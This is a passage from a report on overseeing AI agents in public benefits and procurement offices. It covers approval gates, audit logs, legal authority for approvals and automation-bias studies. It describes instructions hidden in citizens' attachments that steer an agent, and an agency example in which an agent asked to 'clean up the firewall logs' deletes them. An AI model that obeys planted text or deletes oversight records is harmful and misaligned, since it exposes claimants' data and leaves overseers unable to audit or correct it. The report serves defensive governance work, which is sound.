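Instructions hidden in a document are harder to handle, because reading documents is the agent's job. A citizen's attachment might contain text addressed to the agent, perhaps placed where a human reader would miss it. A language model has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only analyse. The Government of Canada advises departments to treat everything an agent reads as data, to remove links and scripts, and to give the agent read-only access with external sharing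 turned off. These measures help, but removing scripts does not remove instructions written in ordinary language.

If such text leads the agent to propose a payment, the gate holds the proposal like any other. But the text may affect which documents the agent opens and how it describes them, so the proposal may look well supported to the reviewer. The text may also lead the agent to misuse an action that needs no approval, such as a search that sends a claimant's details to an outside service. As Pollishetty and Cargill note, approval cannot stop effects that the rules already allow. The actions that need no approval therefore deserve as much scrutiny as those that do.

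### Separation of duties

Accountants have long required one person to add a supplier to the books and another to pay it, so that fraud takes two people. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners apply this idea, called *separation of duties*, to AI agents. They suggest roles such as a reader, an orchestrator and an actuator, with clear boundaries between them.

In the benefits office, the reader would open case files and extract facts but could not submit anything. The orchestrator would use those facts to prepare proposals without opening the attachments. The actuator is the executor described above. An instruction hidden in an attachment would then reach only the reader, which cannot act on it. But if the reader passes on free text, it may pass on the instruction too. The reader should therefore fill in fixed fields where it can, such as a date of admission, even though these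 will lose some of the detail a reviewer needs.

The same agencies suggest having several agents approve moderate-risk actions, and adding a human approver for high-risk ones. Agents that run on the same model may miss the same problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who have each read the file.

The people involved in approvals also need separate duties. An official who told the agent to prepare a proposal should not approve it. The technician who maintains the list of steps that need approval should not be able to approve steps, and a second person should confirm any change to the list. Even so, *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* lists fraud by an authorised person among the problems that its controls do not cover. For example, if a reviewer approves a payment to her cousin, all the checks in the execution rule will pass.

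### The record of each proposal

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call for an auditable chain that runs from the source data through the recommendation and the decision to the action and its effect. For the proposed suspension, the office would need to keep the following:

| Part of the record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Proposal | The suspension, letter and reasons, exactly as the reviewer saw them |
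| Evidence | The documents the agent opened, those it did not open, and the version of the file |
| Agent | Which agent and AI model made the proposal, and under which instructions |
| Rules | The versions of the benefit rule and of the gate's list of steps |
| Decision | The reviewer's name and authority, the time, and her reasons |
| Recheck | The result of each condition on 30 April |
| Outcome | What the payment system reported, and what the man received |
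| Later events | Any correction, reversal or appeal |

The record should cover rejected, expired and withdrawn proposals too. If reviewers often reject suspensions because of hospital stays, the office can see that the agent is searching in the wrong place.

Outcomes need to be recorded as well as decisions. Faramesh's log contains only decisions, and Fatmi acknowledges that the log cannot show whether other systems complied with them. If the gate permits the suspension of a payment, for example, the log records the permission but not whether the payment stopped.

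The agent must not be able to alter the log. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a case in which someone asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow it to. The agencies recommend denying agents access to the logs and requiring human approval before any log is deleted.

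Hashes can protect the log from people as well. In Faramesh, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if anyone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A person who controls the entire log could still recalculate every later hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing the hashes outside the organisation, using a blockchain, though a public body could more simply send each day's last hash to its auditor. A hash can prove that a document has not changed since a certain time, but not that its contents are true.

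Commercial software may not provide all of this. Pollishetty and Cargill examined ten systems for running agents and judged that none produced an approval record that an outsider could verify.

A full record also creates a second copy of sensitive information. The Government of Canada advises logging the type of information that an agent sends to a tool, and the actual values only when oversight, security or programme integrity requires them. An office can keep a full record without the second copy by storing the letter and the medical evidence in the protected case file and only their hashes in the log. It must then keep the documents for as long as someone might challenge the decision, because nobody can recover a document from its hash.

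### Reversing a wrongly approved step

Suppose the clerk puts the hospital's letter in the wrong file, the suspension goes ahead and the man does not receive his €800 on 1 May. Staff find the letter on 12 May. They cannot simply move the proposal back to an earlier state, because the missed payment has already had consequences. The office has to take new steps to make up for the suspension.

Tallam borrows this approach from database design, where each action in a long series has a matching action that compensates for it. Tallam's architecture sorts actions by whether the system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for the last group. The system can only partly compensate for most steps in case handling.

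| Step | What the office can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a payment | Restart it and pay the arrears | Late rent, debt or missed medicine |
| Send a wrong letter | Send a correction | Whatever the person did after reading the first one |
| Exclude a bidder | Readmit the firm before the award | A lost contract, if another firm has already signed |
| Send a medical report to the wrong person | Ask for its return and notify the claimant | The recipient has read it |

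Restarting the payment is a consequential step, so it would normally need approval, and the man would be without money while he waited for it. To avoid this, Tallam suggests that a policy permitting an action under some condition also permit the compensating action if the condition stops being true. In the benefits office, the reviewer could approve the suspension and, at the same time, its reversal if the completed form arrives by 30 June. The software could then restore the payment the day the form arrived.

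The risk is small, because if the software wrongly restores one payment, the office loses €800 and may be able to recover it. But the condition has to be one that ordinary software can check, such as whether the form has arrived. A person still has to judge whether the man had a good reason.

Staff should then correct every system that received the wrong information. If the payment office told the housing department about the suspension, the man could lose his rent support even after his disability payment resumes. The log should list such messages between departments. Staff should leave the original entry unchanged and link the correction to it, since the man may need the original for a complaint or an appeal.

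The office also has to find out whether the same fault affected anyone else. The clerk may have misfiled other letters that morning, so staff should search the log for every step that went ahead on files missing those letters. The Government of Canada suggests measuring how long it takes to pause an agent, how long it takes to fix a problem and how many cases were affected. An office can measure all three in a drill by reversing a test suspension before it lets the executor carry out a real one.

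## Who may approve, and what the law counts as a human decision

Before the executor suspends a payment, it checks that the official who approved the suspension has authority for that kind of step. Software can do this only if the office has already worked out who holds the legal power and how they came to hold it. A separate body of law, mostly on data protection and AI, covers how much an official must contribute before a decision counts as human. An approval can fail because the reviewer, however careful, lacks the power to suspend a payment, or because an official who has that power approved without looking.

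### How a power reaches an official

A statute usually gives a power to an office-holder, such as a minister or a tax commissioner, who cannot use it personally in every case. Other officials therefore need a lawful way to act for that person.

In the UK, officials can usually exercise their minister's powers without written delegation. Lawyers call this the Carltona principle, after a 1943 case about a factory the government had requisitioned. The company argued that one of the Commissioners of Works should have made the decision personally, rather than an assistant secretary in the ministry. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one, so responsible officials act under their authority. "Public business could not be carried on if that were not the case," he added, in a passage Lord Kerr quotes in the UK Supreme Court's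 *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020).

The principle depends on a responsible official, so it offers no obvious basis for an AI agent to use a minister's power. Parliament can provide that basis by statute. For example, UK social security law has since 1998 allowed a computer to make decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. A UK benefits office might therefore be free to let software suspend payments, in which case limiting the software to proposals would be the office's own choice.

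In other systems, officials pass the power down in writing. Australian tax law lets the Commissioner of Taxation waive interest on late tax. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, the Commissioner had delegated this power to a Deputy Commissioner, and an officer in Hobart was authorised to use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. An office that relies on such an arrangement has to check every delegation and authorisation, because the officer's authorisation has no effect if the delegation above it has lapsed.

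US federal contracting officers hold a written certificate of appointment, or *warrant*, which states any limits on their authority, such as a maximum contract value. They can commit the government only within those limits. The supplier bears most of the risk of a mistake about that authority, because the US Supreme Court held in *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v Merrill* (1947) that anyone who deals with the government must find out whether the official has the authority they claim. An official who does have the authority can sometimes approve an unauthorised purchase afterwards, which is called *ratification*.

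### Approval by the wrong official

A decision made without authority cannot always be ratified, and the lack of authority may come to light decades later. In 1973 the UK government was detaining suspected terrorists in Northern Ireland without trial. The law allowed a temporary detention order "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that someone was involved in terrorism. The Secretary of State or a junior minister could sign the order.

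On 21 July 1973 a junior minister signed an interim custody order for Gerry Adams, who later led the political party Sinn Féin. Adams tried to escape twice and was sentenced to a total of four and a half years for the attempts. In 2009 he learned of a 1974 legal opinion in which a government lawyer had concluded that the Secretary of State probably had to consider each case personally. There was no evidence that the Secretary of State had considered Adams's case.

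In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the order was invalid. Adams had therefore not been in lawful custody, and the court quashed both convictions for trying to escape from it. Lord Kerr relied mainly on the wording of the law, which dealt with making an order and signing it in separate paragraphs. He also considered the power momentous, because it allowed detention without trial for a potentially unlimited time. Deciding each case personally would not have overwhelmed the Secretary of State, since a later holder of the post had considered every case himself. Courts had earlier let junior ministers set minimum terms for life prisoners, but there were more of those cases, at least 274 in 1990.

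Lawyers disagreed about how far the judgment reaches. Lord Kerr doubted, without deciding the point, whether courts should presume that officials may act for a minister. He preferred to look at the structure and language of each statute and the gravity of the consequences. Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment* suggests that government may have to reconsider its general assumption that officials have this authority. Daly (2020), in *Escape from Carltona?*, finds the result consistent with earlier cases and expects limited effects. Daly's prediction seems more likely to hold for benefits, because no minister could personally consider every suspended payment. An office should still check each power before letting officials approve its use.

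The case also shows why a record of signatures is not enough. The order was invalid because the right person had not made the decision, but software that checked only the signature would have accepted it, since the junior minister was entitled to sign.

### A letter without a decision

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer in Hobart spoke to both men, keyed some details into a template and had the resulting letter sent without reading it. The letter agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this payout figure as "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, relied on it to borrow money and paid on time. The tax office later said it would waive only a small part of the interest.

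Pintarich argued that the tax office had already used its power when it sent the letter, so it could not decide again. The case therefore depended on whether the computer-generated letter was a decision, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains.

Two of the three judges said the letter was not a decision to waive interest. They agreed that it naturally read as settling the whole debt, but held that such a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had not yet considered the waiver, so there was no conclusion for the letter to express. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success.

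Justice Kerr dissented. He wrote that the expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", and pointed to an Australian statute that already lets a computer program decide for an agency. He would have asked whether the officer was following the office's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. Otherwise, he argued, an agency could disown its letters by citing what its officer had been thinking. Kerr doubted the majority's view that such cases would be rare.

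Kerr's objection matters more for an office whose agent drafts every letter. But the majority's test may not apply to every law, because the judges in *Pintarich* were interpreting one section of a tax statute, and both sides accepted that waiving interest required a decision.

A reviewer who approves a suspension after a quick glance has still reached a conclusion, so the judgment does not make every careless approval void. The greater risk is that the letter contains text she never saw. If the agent's letter also demands repayment of €2,400 but the approval screen shows only the suspension, a court that followed the majority could find that nobody had decided on the repayment. By then the claimant might have borrowed money to pay it. The approval gate prevents this by sending only the text she approved.

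### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for explicit consent, decisions necessary for a contract, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public bodies usually need such a law. The right belongs to individuals, so a company cannot rely on it when an agent proposes to exclude its bid.

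In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether a credit score could itself be such a decision. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the lenders who used its scores made the decisions.

The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice also wanted to close a gap, because if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not have demanded an explanation from the company that knew how the score worked.

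A public body that buys fraud scores from a vendor is in a similar position to the bank. A benefits office with its own agent differs because it both produces the proposal and makes the decision, and the claimant can ask it about both. The court's reasoning is still relevant if reviewers approve nearly every proposal. A high approval rate doesn't prove that the agent is deciding, since the agent may usually be right, but the office needs other evidence that its reviewers reach their own conclusions.

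### Meaningful involvement in the UK

On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's own version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. The new provisions do not apply to decisions made before that date. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

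The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The same test applies to law enforcement under the part of the Data Protection Act 2018 headed *Automated individual decision-making*, so it could cover a police investigation into benefit fraud.

The law itself does not spell out what makes involvement meaningful. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, gives five criteria. The person involved should:

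- review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects organisations to apply these criteria to every decision and to record how the person was involved. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering its data does not count as human involvement either. In triage, if a place in the queue significantly affects claimants, an office that approves a sorting rule and checks one placement in ten is making solely automated decisions about the other nine.

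The ICO does not treat an automatic step as the system's decision when the system is only applying a simple rule that a person has set. For example, a business may decide in advance which payment cards to accept, and a machine then rejects the others. On that reading, automatically reversing a suspension when a missing form arrives would not be the system's decision if a reviewer had approved that condition in advance.

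A decision that fails the test can still be lawful, but the organisation then has further duties. It must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and have a human review it if they ask. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), it must act on the person's request within one month, or up to three if the request is complex. This review cannot make up for a token approval, because it happens after the decision.

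A disability payment raises a more serious problem because the file contains medical evidence. The UK GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that use health data. To make one, the office would need either the claimant's explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a law or contract that justifies the decision. Without either, the suspension could be unlawful if the reviewer merely clicks "approve".

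The statutory test is in force, but the five criteria are not yet final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the guidance as a draft under consultation, which will inform a statutory code of practice. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected the final guidance before the end of 2026. The ICO has since become the Information Commission, a change it had announced for 30 September (ICO, 2026).

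The regulator is also working on rules for agents. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), a call for evidence in October mentioned human approval of high-risk actions as an emerging approach and suggested that organisations register each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026) says the regulator plans to publish guidance in spring 2027.

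### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the *provider*, which develops a high-risk system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

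The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. It is less clear whether the list covers procurement. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes it as covering the award of public contracts, but none of the list's eight headings mentions procurement. A body that uses AI to flag suspicious tenders should therefore get legal advice on whether that use is high-risk.

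Under Article 14, the provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checks. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that the duty falls on the provider, although the bias occurs in the deployer's office and depends partly on how that office organises its work. A software company can put a warning on the approval screen, but it cannot give the reviewer fewer cases. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that an official relied too much on a system is difficult if nobody can say what the correct decision would have been.

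The Act requires people to be able to intervene, which is weaker than requiring them to approve. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law exempts some uses from this rule in areas such as policing and border control.

None of these duties applies yet to an AI agent that handles benefits cases. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

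### Rules for government agencies

In the United States, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, sets requirements for federal agencies' use of *high-impact* AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights or access to public services. M-25-21 presumes that systems that determine eligibility for benefits are high-impact. A system can be high-impact even with human oversight, so an agency cannot avoid the rules by limiting its agent to proposals.

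Agencies must ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases". They must also train the people who operate the system, and offer those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The memorandum does not define suitable oversight or require an official to approve each decision. Agencies must build in a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only where this is practicable and consistent with their existing practices. A fail-closed gate does not always minimise that risk, because blocking a first payment can do serious harm.

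Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they met these requirements, and must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not meet them. Limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency with too few reviewers might try to use the second ground, but it would have to report the waiver to the White House budget office within 30 days and normally publish a summary.

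Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019 and amended several times, is more specific about who decides. A federal department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the answers place the system at one of four impact levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse. Training requirements increase with the impact level.

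Australia's technical standard for AI in government has had an addendum on AI agents since June 2026. The Australian Government requires agencies to make a human accountable for decisions that result from these systems. For oversight, it accepts either a human in the loop, who takes part before an action goes ahead, or a human *on* the loop, who observes while the system runs autonomously and intervenes when needed.

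Monitoring alone would not satisfy the propose-only arrangement, because a payment could stop before the official watching the system noticed. It also fits poorly with the Australian advice that a human should approve payments and entitlements in advance. An agency could resolve this by requiring prior approval for payments and entitlements and monitoring the other steps. The government presents the addendum as best-practice guidance, but words the criteria on accountability and oversight as things agencies "must" do.

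### How the rules compare

| Rule | Must a person approve each step? | Must the person be named? | Competence | If that person is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (in force) | A person must take part in significant decisions, unless an exception applies | No | Not specified | No rule |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A (in force), with the ICO's draft guidance | Not always, but safeguards apply if nobody is meaningfully involved | No, but the ICO wants a record of the involvement | Training, qualifications and authority, under the guidance | No rule |
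| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 for benefits) | No, except to confirm biometric matches | Only in logs of biometric checks | Competence, training and authority | No rule |
| US M-25-21 (from April 2025) | No, but oversight must be suitable | Only the official who accepts the system's risk must sign | Periodic training on the specific system | Only a general fail-safe, where practicable |
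| Canada's directive (in force) | A person makes the final decision at the two higher impact levels | No | Training that increases with impact | No rule |
| Australia's addendum (from June 2026) | No, monitoring is also acceptable | A human must be accountable | Not specified in the oversight criteria | Escalation routes, but no specific rule in the oversight criteria |

None of the six requires the full propose-only arrangement, though Canada comes closest for high-impact decisions. An office that adopts the arrangement is therefore mostly setting its own standard, and should write that standard into its internal rules so that a manager can't quietly relax it when the queue grows.

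The rules are weakest on what happens when no overseer is available. They describe what a competent overseer should be able to do, and are written as if one will always be present. Canada's separate guide on agents covers unavailable officials, but it is advice for departments and not part of the directive.

The rules on AI do not give anyone the legal power to act. M-25-21 leaves officials' existing authorities unchanged, so a contracting officer still needs a warrant that covers the contract's value, however well she understands the software. The office must check that the person approving a proposal meets both the AI rules and the rules on legal authority at the time she approves it.

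### The reviewer register

The approval gate needs a register of reviewers that software can read. This invented entry is for one reviewer in the benefits office.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Name and post | A. Keller, senior officer, disability team |
| Powers | Suspend or restore a disability payment |
| Source of the powers | Delegation signed by the agency's director on 12 January 2026 |
| Excluded steps | Ending an award permanently |
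| Financial limit | €10,000 per case over 12 months |
| Valid from and to | 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2027 |
| Training | Course on this agent, valid until 3 March 2027 |
| Conflicts of interest | Two case files and one supplier she may not act on |

The office should copy officials' powers and limits into its register from the signed delegation rather than ask officials what they are. The Hobart officer in *Pintarich* believed he needed a senior colleague's approval to waive more than A$75,000, and he gave this belief as the reason he had made no decision. In fact, he had authority to waive the full amount, roughly A$335,000. He would have seen this in a register that listed the correct limit.

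The excluded steps should include any power that a minister or another office-holder must use personally. Software cannot identify these powers from a job title, so a lawyer has to read each statute, as the judges did in *Adams*, and record whether the power is personal before the office connects that kind of step to the gate.

A financial limit needs a rule for valuing each step. Suspending a payment of €800 a month has no fixed value, but over 12 months it comes to €9,600, just within the reviewer's limit. Limits on contracts also need a rule against splitting. The agent could propose three €10,000 changes to the same contract to a contracting official who may approve changes worth up to €25,000. Each change is within her limit, but they total €30,000, so the gate should add them up.

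The register should take a daily feed from the personnel system as well as storing delegation dates, because an official may change jobs months before her delegation expires. It should also record when she was trained, since the ICO's criteria, the AI Act and M-25-21 all treat training as a condition of proper oversight. A training date shows only that she took a course, so her manager has to assess whether she can judge a medical report.

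Software can detect some conflicts of interest by comparing a reviewer's declared shareholdings with the owners of a bidding firm, but it will not detect that a claimant is her cousin. She should therefore have to confirm on the approval screen that she has no connection to the case, and be able to pass it to a colleague without explaining why. The register only needs to record which cases she may not act on. Storing the reasons would create a file on officials' families and finances that most users of the register do not need to see.

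The office must keep old entries in its register, because it may have to prove who had authority on a particular day. The Supreme Court ruled on Adams's detention almost 47 years after the order. Few benefit disputes will last that long, but if the register lists only current powers, the office could not use it to show who had authority to approve a suspension last year.

These conditions can leave fewer reviewers able to act than the staff list suggests. Suppose four of the office's five reviewers have a delegation that covers disability suspensions. If one of the four let her training lapse last week, another used to live next door to the claimant, and a third is on leave, only one official can approve the suspension.

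## Whether the reviewer's approval is a real check

An office can use the reviewer register to confirm that the one official left has the power and training to approve a suspension, but not to tell whether she would notice the telephone note about the hospital stay. Her approval is a real check only to the extent that she rejects wrong proposals and approves right ones, and the office can estimate how well she does both.

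### How many errors get through

The number of wrong steps that an office approves depends on three quantities:

```
errors that pass = proposals × agent's error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses
```

Suppose the agent in the benefits office is wrong in 9% of its 120 daily proposals, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. The office then approves about 120 × 0.09 × 0.40 = 4.3 wrong proposals a day, or about 86 in a month of 20 working days. If reviewers catch only 30%, it approves about 7.6 a day. All these rates are illustrative.

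| Agent's error rate | Share of errors caught | Wrong proposals per day | Wrong steps approved per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 60% | 10.8 | 4.3 |
| 9% | 30% | 10.8 | 7.6 |
| 4.5% | 60% | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| 4.5% | 20% | 5.4 | 4.3 |

In the last row, the agent makes half as many errors as in the first, but the office approves just as many wrong steps because its reviewers have become less careful. This could easily happen. People tend to over-trust a system that has performed reliably, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

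The formula leaves out correct proposals that reviewers reject. If they reject 5% of the 109 correct proposals, that adds about five mistakes a day, some of which may deny a person money. The formula also leaves out steps that the agent should have proposed but did not. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes *commission errors*, in which people follow wrong advice, from *omission errors*, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. If the agent never proposes restarting a payment, the reviewer has nothing to approve or reject. The office can find such cases only by checking some files for which the agent made no proposal.

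An office cannot take the agent's error rate from a vendor's test results. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, used a language model, with expert checks, to examine 1,304 papers on *benchmarks*, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare AI agents. They looked for benchmarks that use realistic public-sector tasks, link them as in a real process, and report cost and fairness. None met all the criteria, and the largest gaps were in public-sector relevance and in what the benchmarks measured. An agent may score well on isolated questions and still fail when one task depends on the result of another, such as when a suspension depends on the search for a form. The office therefore has to measure the error rate on its own case files, and separately for different groups of claimants.

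### What experiments show about the catch rate

Research on how public officials respond to algorithms predates today's language models. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands in 2022. They found no general automation bias, since participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's. In one experiment they found selective acceptance, meaning that people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned. They did not find this pattern among civil servants, whom they tested shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made officials wary of it.

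The recent experiment closest to benefits work found a much larger problem. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers who help people apply for food stamps at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Recruitment ran from May to July 2025. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

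On average, the suggestions helped. The control group answered 49% of questions correctly. Caseworkers with the best chatbots scored 27 percentage points higher, and even those with the worst scored 8 points higher. But wrong suggestions seriously reduced accuracy, as the results for 35 of the questions show.

| Difficulty | Correct answers with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
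|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11 questions) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20 questions) | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer unaided, although only four questions were easy. The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they reported following about 70% of suggestions, whatever the quality. Years of experience made little difference.

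Authorised reviewers should do better than the caseworkers in the experiment, who cover a dozen or more programmes, advise people rather than decide claims, and had to answer without looking anything up. Reviewers specialise in one kind of decision and can open the case file. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how reviewers perform when they judge a proposal from the approval screen alone than when they also read the file.

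A reviewer who can see the evidence may still accept a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced, even though they had the image in front of them. Reading a mammogram takes judgement, though, and it is easier to check whether a form has arrived.

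#### Why the results conflict

Other studies have found much less automation bias, and some have found the opposite. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on judges who see a computed risk score before deciding matters such as bail or sentencing. The scores had at most modest effects, and judges often overrode them. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, reported in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians, so those who had it could have scored higher by following it more often.

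Much of the conflict between findings comes from who took part and what they had at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine experiments that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts did tasks that fitted their own work. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer. Training may matter too. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy had a predicted 8.3% chance of following wrong AI advice on an identification task, compared with 18.2% for the general public.

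The studies also measure different things. A trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' cases for specialists (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*) found that doctors who had its help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt its text, but it doesn't show how many of its errors they caught. A high override rate also doesn't show that judges overrode the right scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little evidence on when overrides improve decisions.

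*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which eight Colorado unemployment-insurance adjudicators wrote follow-up questions to claimants and employers on old cases. They had an AI tool's drafts in some weeks and worked without them in others. All eight called the tool useful and thought it important to edit its drafts. But the tool saved an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance, and quality reviewers who did not know which drafts involved AI saw no significant improvement. The trial did not test whether adjudicators caught errors, but it does show that an office cannot judge a tool by asking officials whether they find it useful.

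None of these experiments gives a catch rate that a benefits office could put into the formula. Together they suggest the rate varies widely with the task and the working conditions, so an office that assumes 60% without measuring its own rate could be badly wrong.

### Whether a weak check is worse than none

In a 2022 review of policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, the American scholar Ben Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He argued that the policies then legitimise faulty systems, because a public body can answer criticism by pointing to the human who approves each decision, and that they shift the blame for a bad system to that person. Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public approves its use.

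The formula seems to contradict Green if the gate is compared with an unsupervised agent, because stopping even 30% of the 10.8 wrong proposals a day is an improvement. But few benefits offices would accept an unsupervised agent. Suppose instead that the comparison is with officials working without an agent, who would make five wrong decisions a day on the same cases. With a 60% catch rate, the office makes slightly fewer mistakes than before (4.3), but with a 30% rate it makes about 50% more (7.6). Green's argument is strongest in the second case, where the office adopted the agent because of the gate and now makes worse decisions.

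Requiring approval also shifts blame from managers to reviewers. Each of the five reviewers handles 24 proposals a day and, at a 60% catch rate, approves about 17 wrong steps a month. The log lists the reviewer's name beside each wrong step, but not the names of the managers who chose the agent and allowed 12 minutes per review. An office could correct this by having a senior official sign to accept responsibility for the expected number of errors before the agent starts work.

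Spatola (2026) warns in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that oversight can become "procedural theater". In his research, people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on ones that supported deliberation, and later missed even obvious errors. An approval screen that shows a fully drafted suspension beside an "approve" button is a system that gives direct answers.

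The main reply to Green is that these failures come from poor working conditions, which an office can change. In FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, the lawyer Arthur Sidney writes that a reviewer may lack the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge a system. He wants agencies to decide, before they deploy a system, who can override or suspend it.

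Some evidence from the Colorado trial supports this reply. Magesh and colleagues also compared questionnaires that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial with those the agency had sent in the same cases. The quality reviewers preferred the trial versions 56% of the time and the originals 26%. The trial adjudicators had no backlog and saw the relevant data in one place. They may also have been more skilled than average, or have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching. The child-protection teams in Colorado, who discussed each report together and reached their own decision, also worked under unusually good conditions.

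Many public bodies do not offer such conditions. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six German officials from federal, state and municipal agencies. The officials said that heavy workloads, and limited digital skills outside specialist units, led staff to see overseeing imperfect digital tools as one more burden. Six people, all recruited through a course on AI, cannot represent the German civil service, but the problem they describe is familiar. A reviewer who must clear 24 proposals by the evening can refuse any of them, but she falls further behind whenever a refusal takes longer than an approval.

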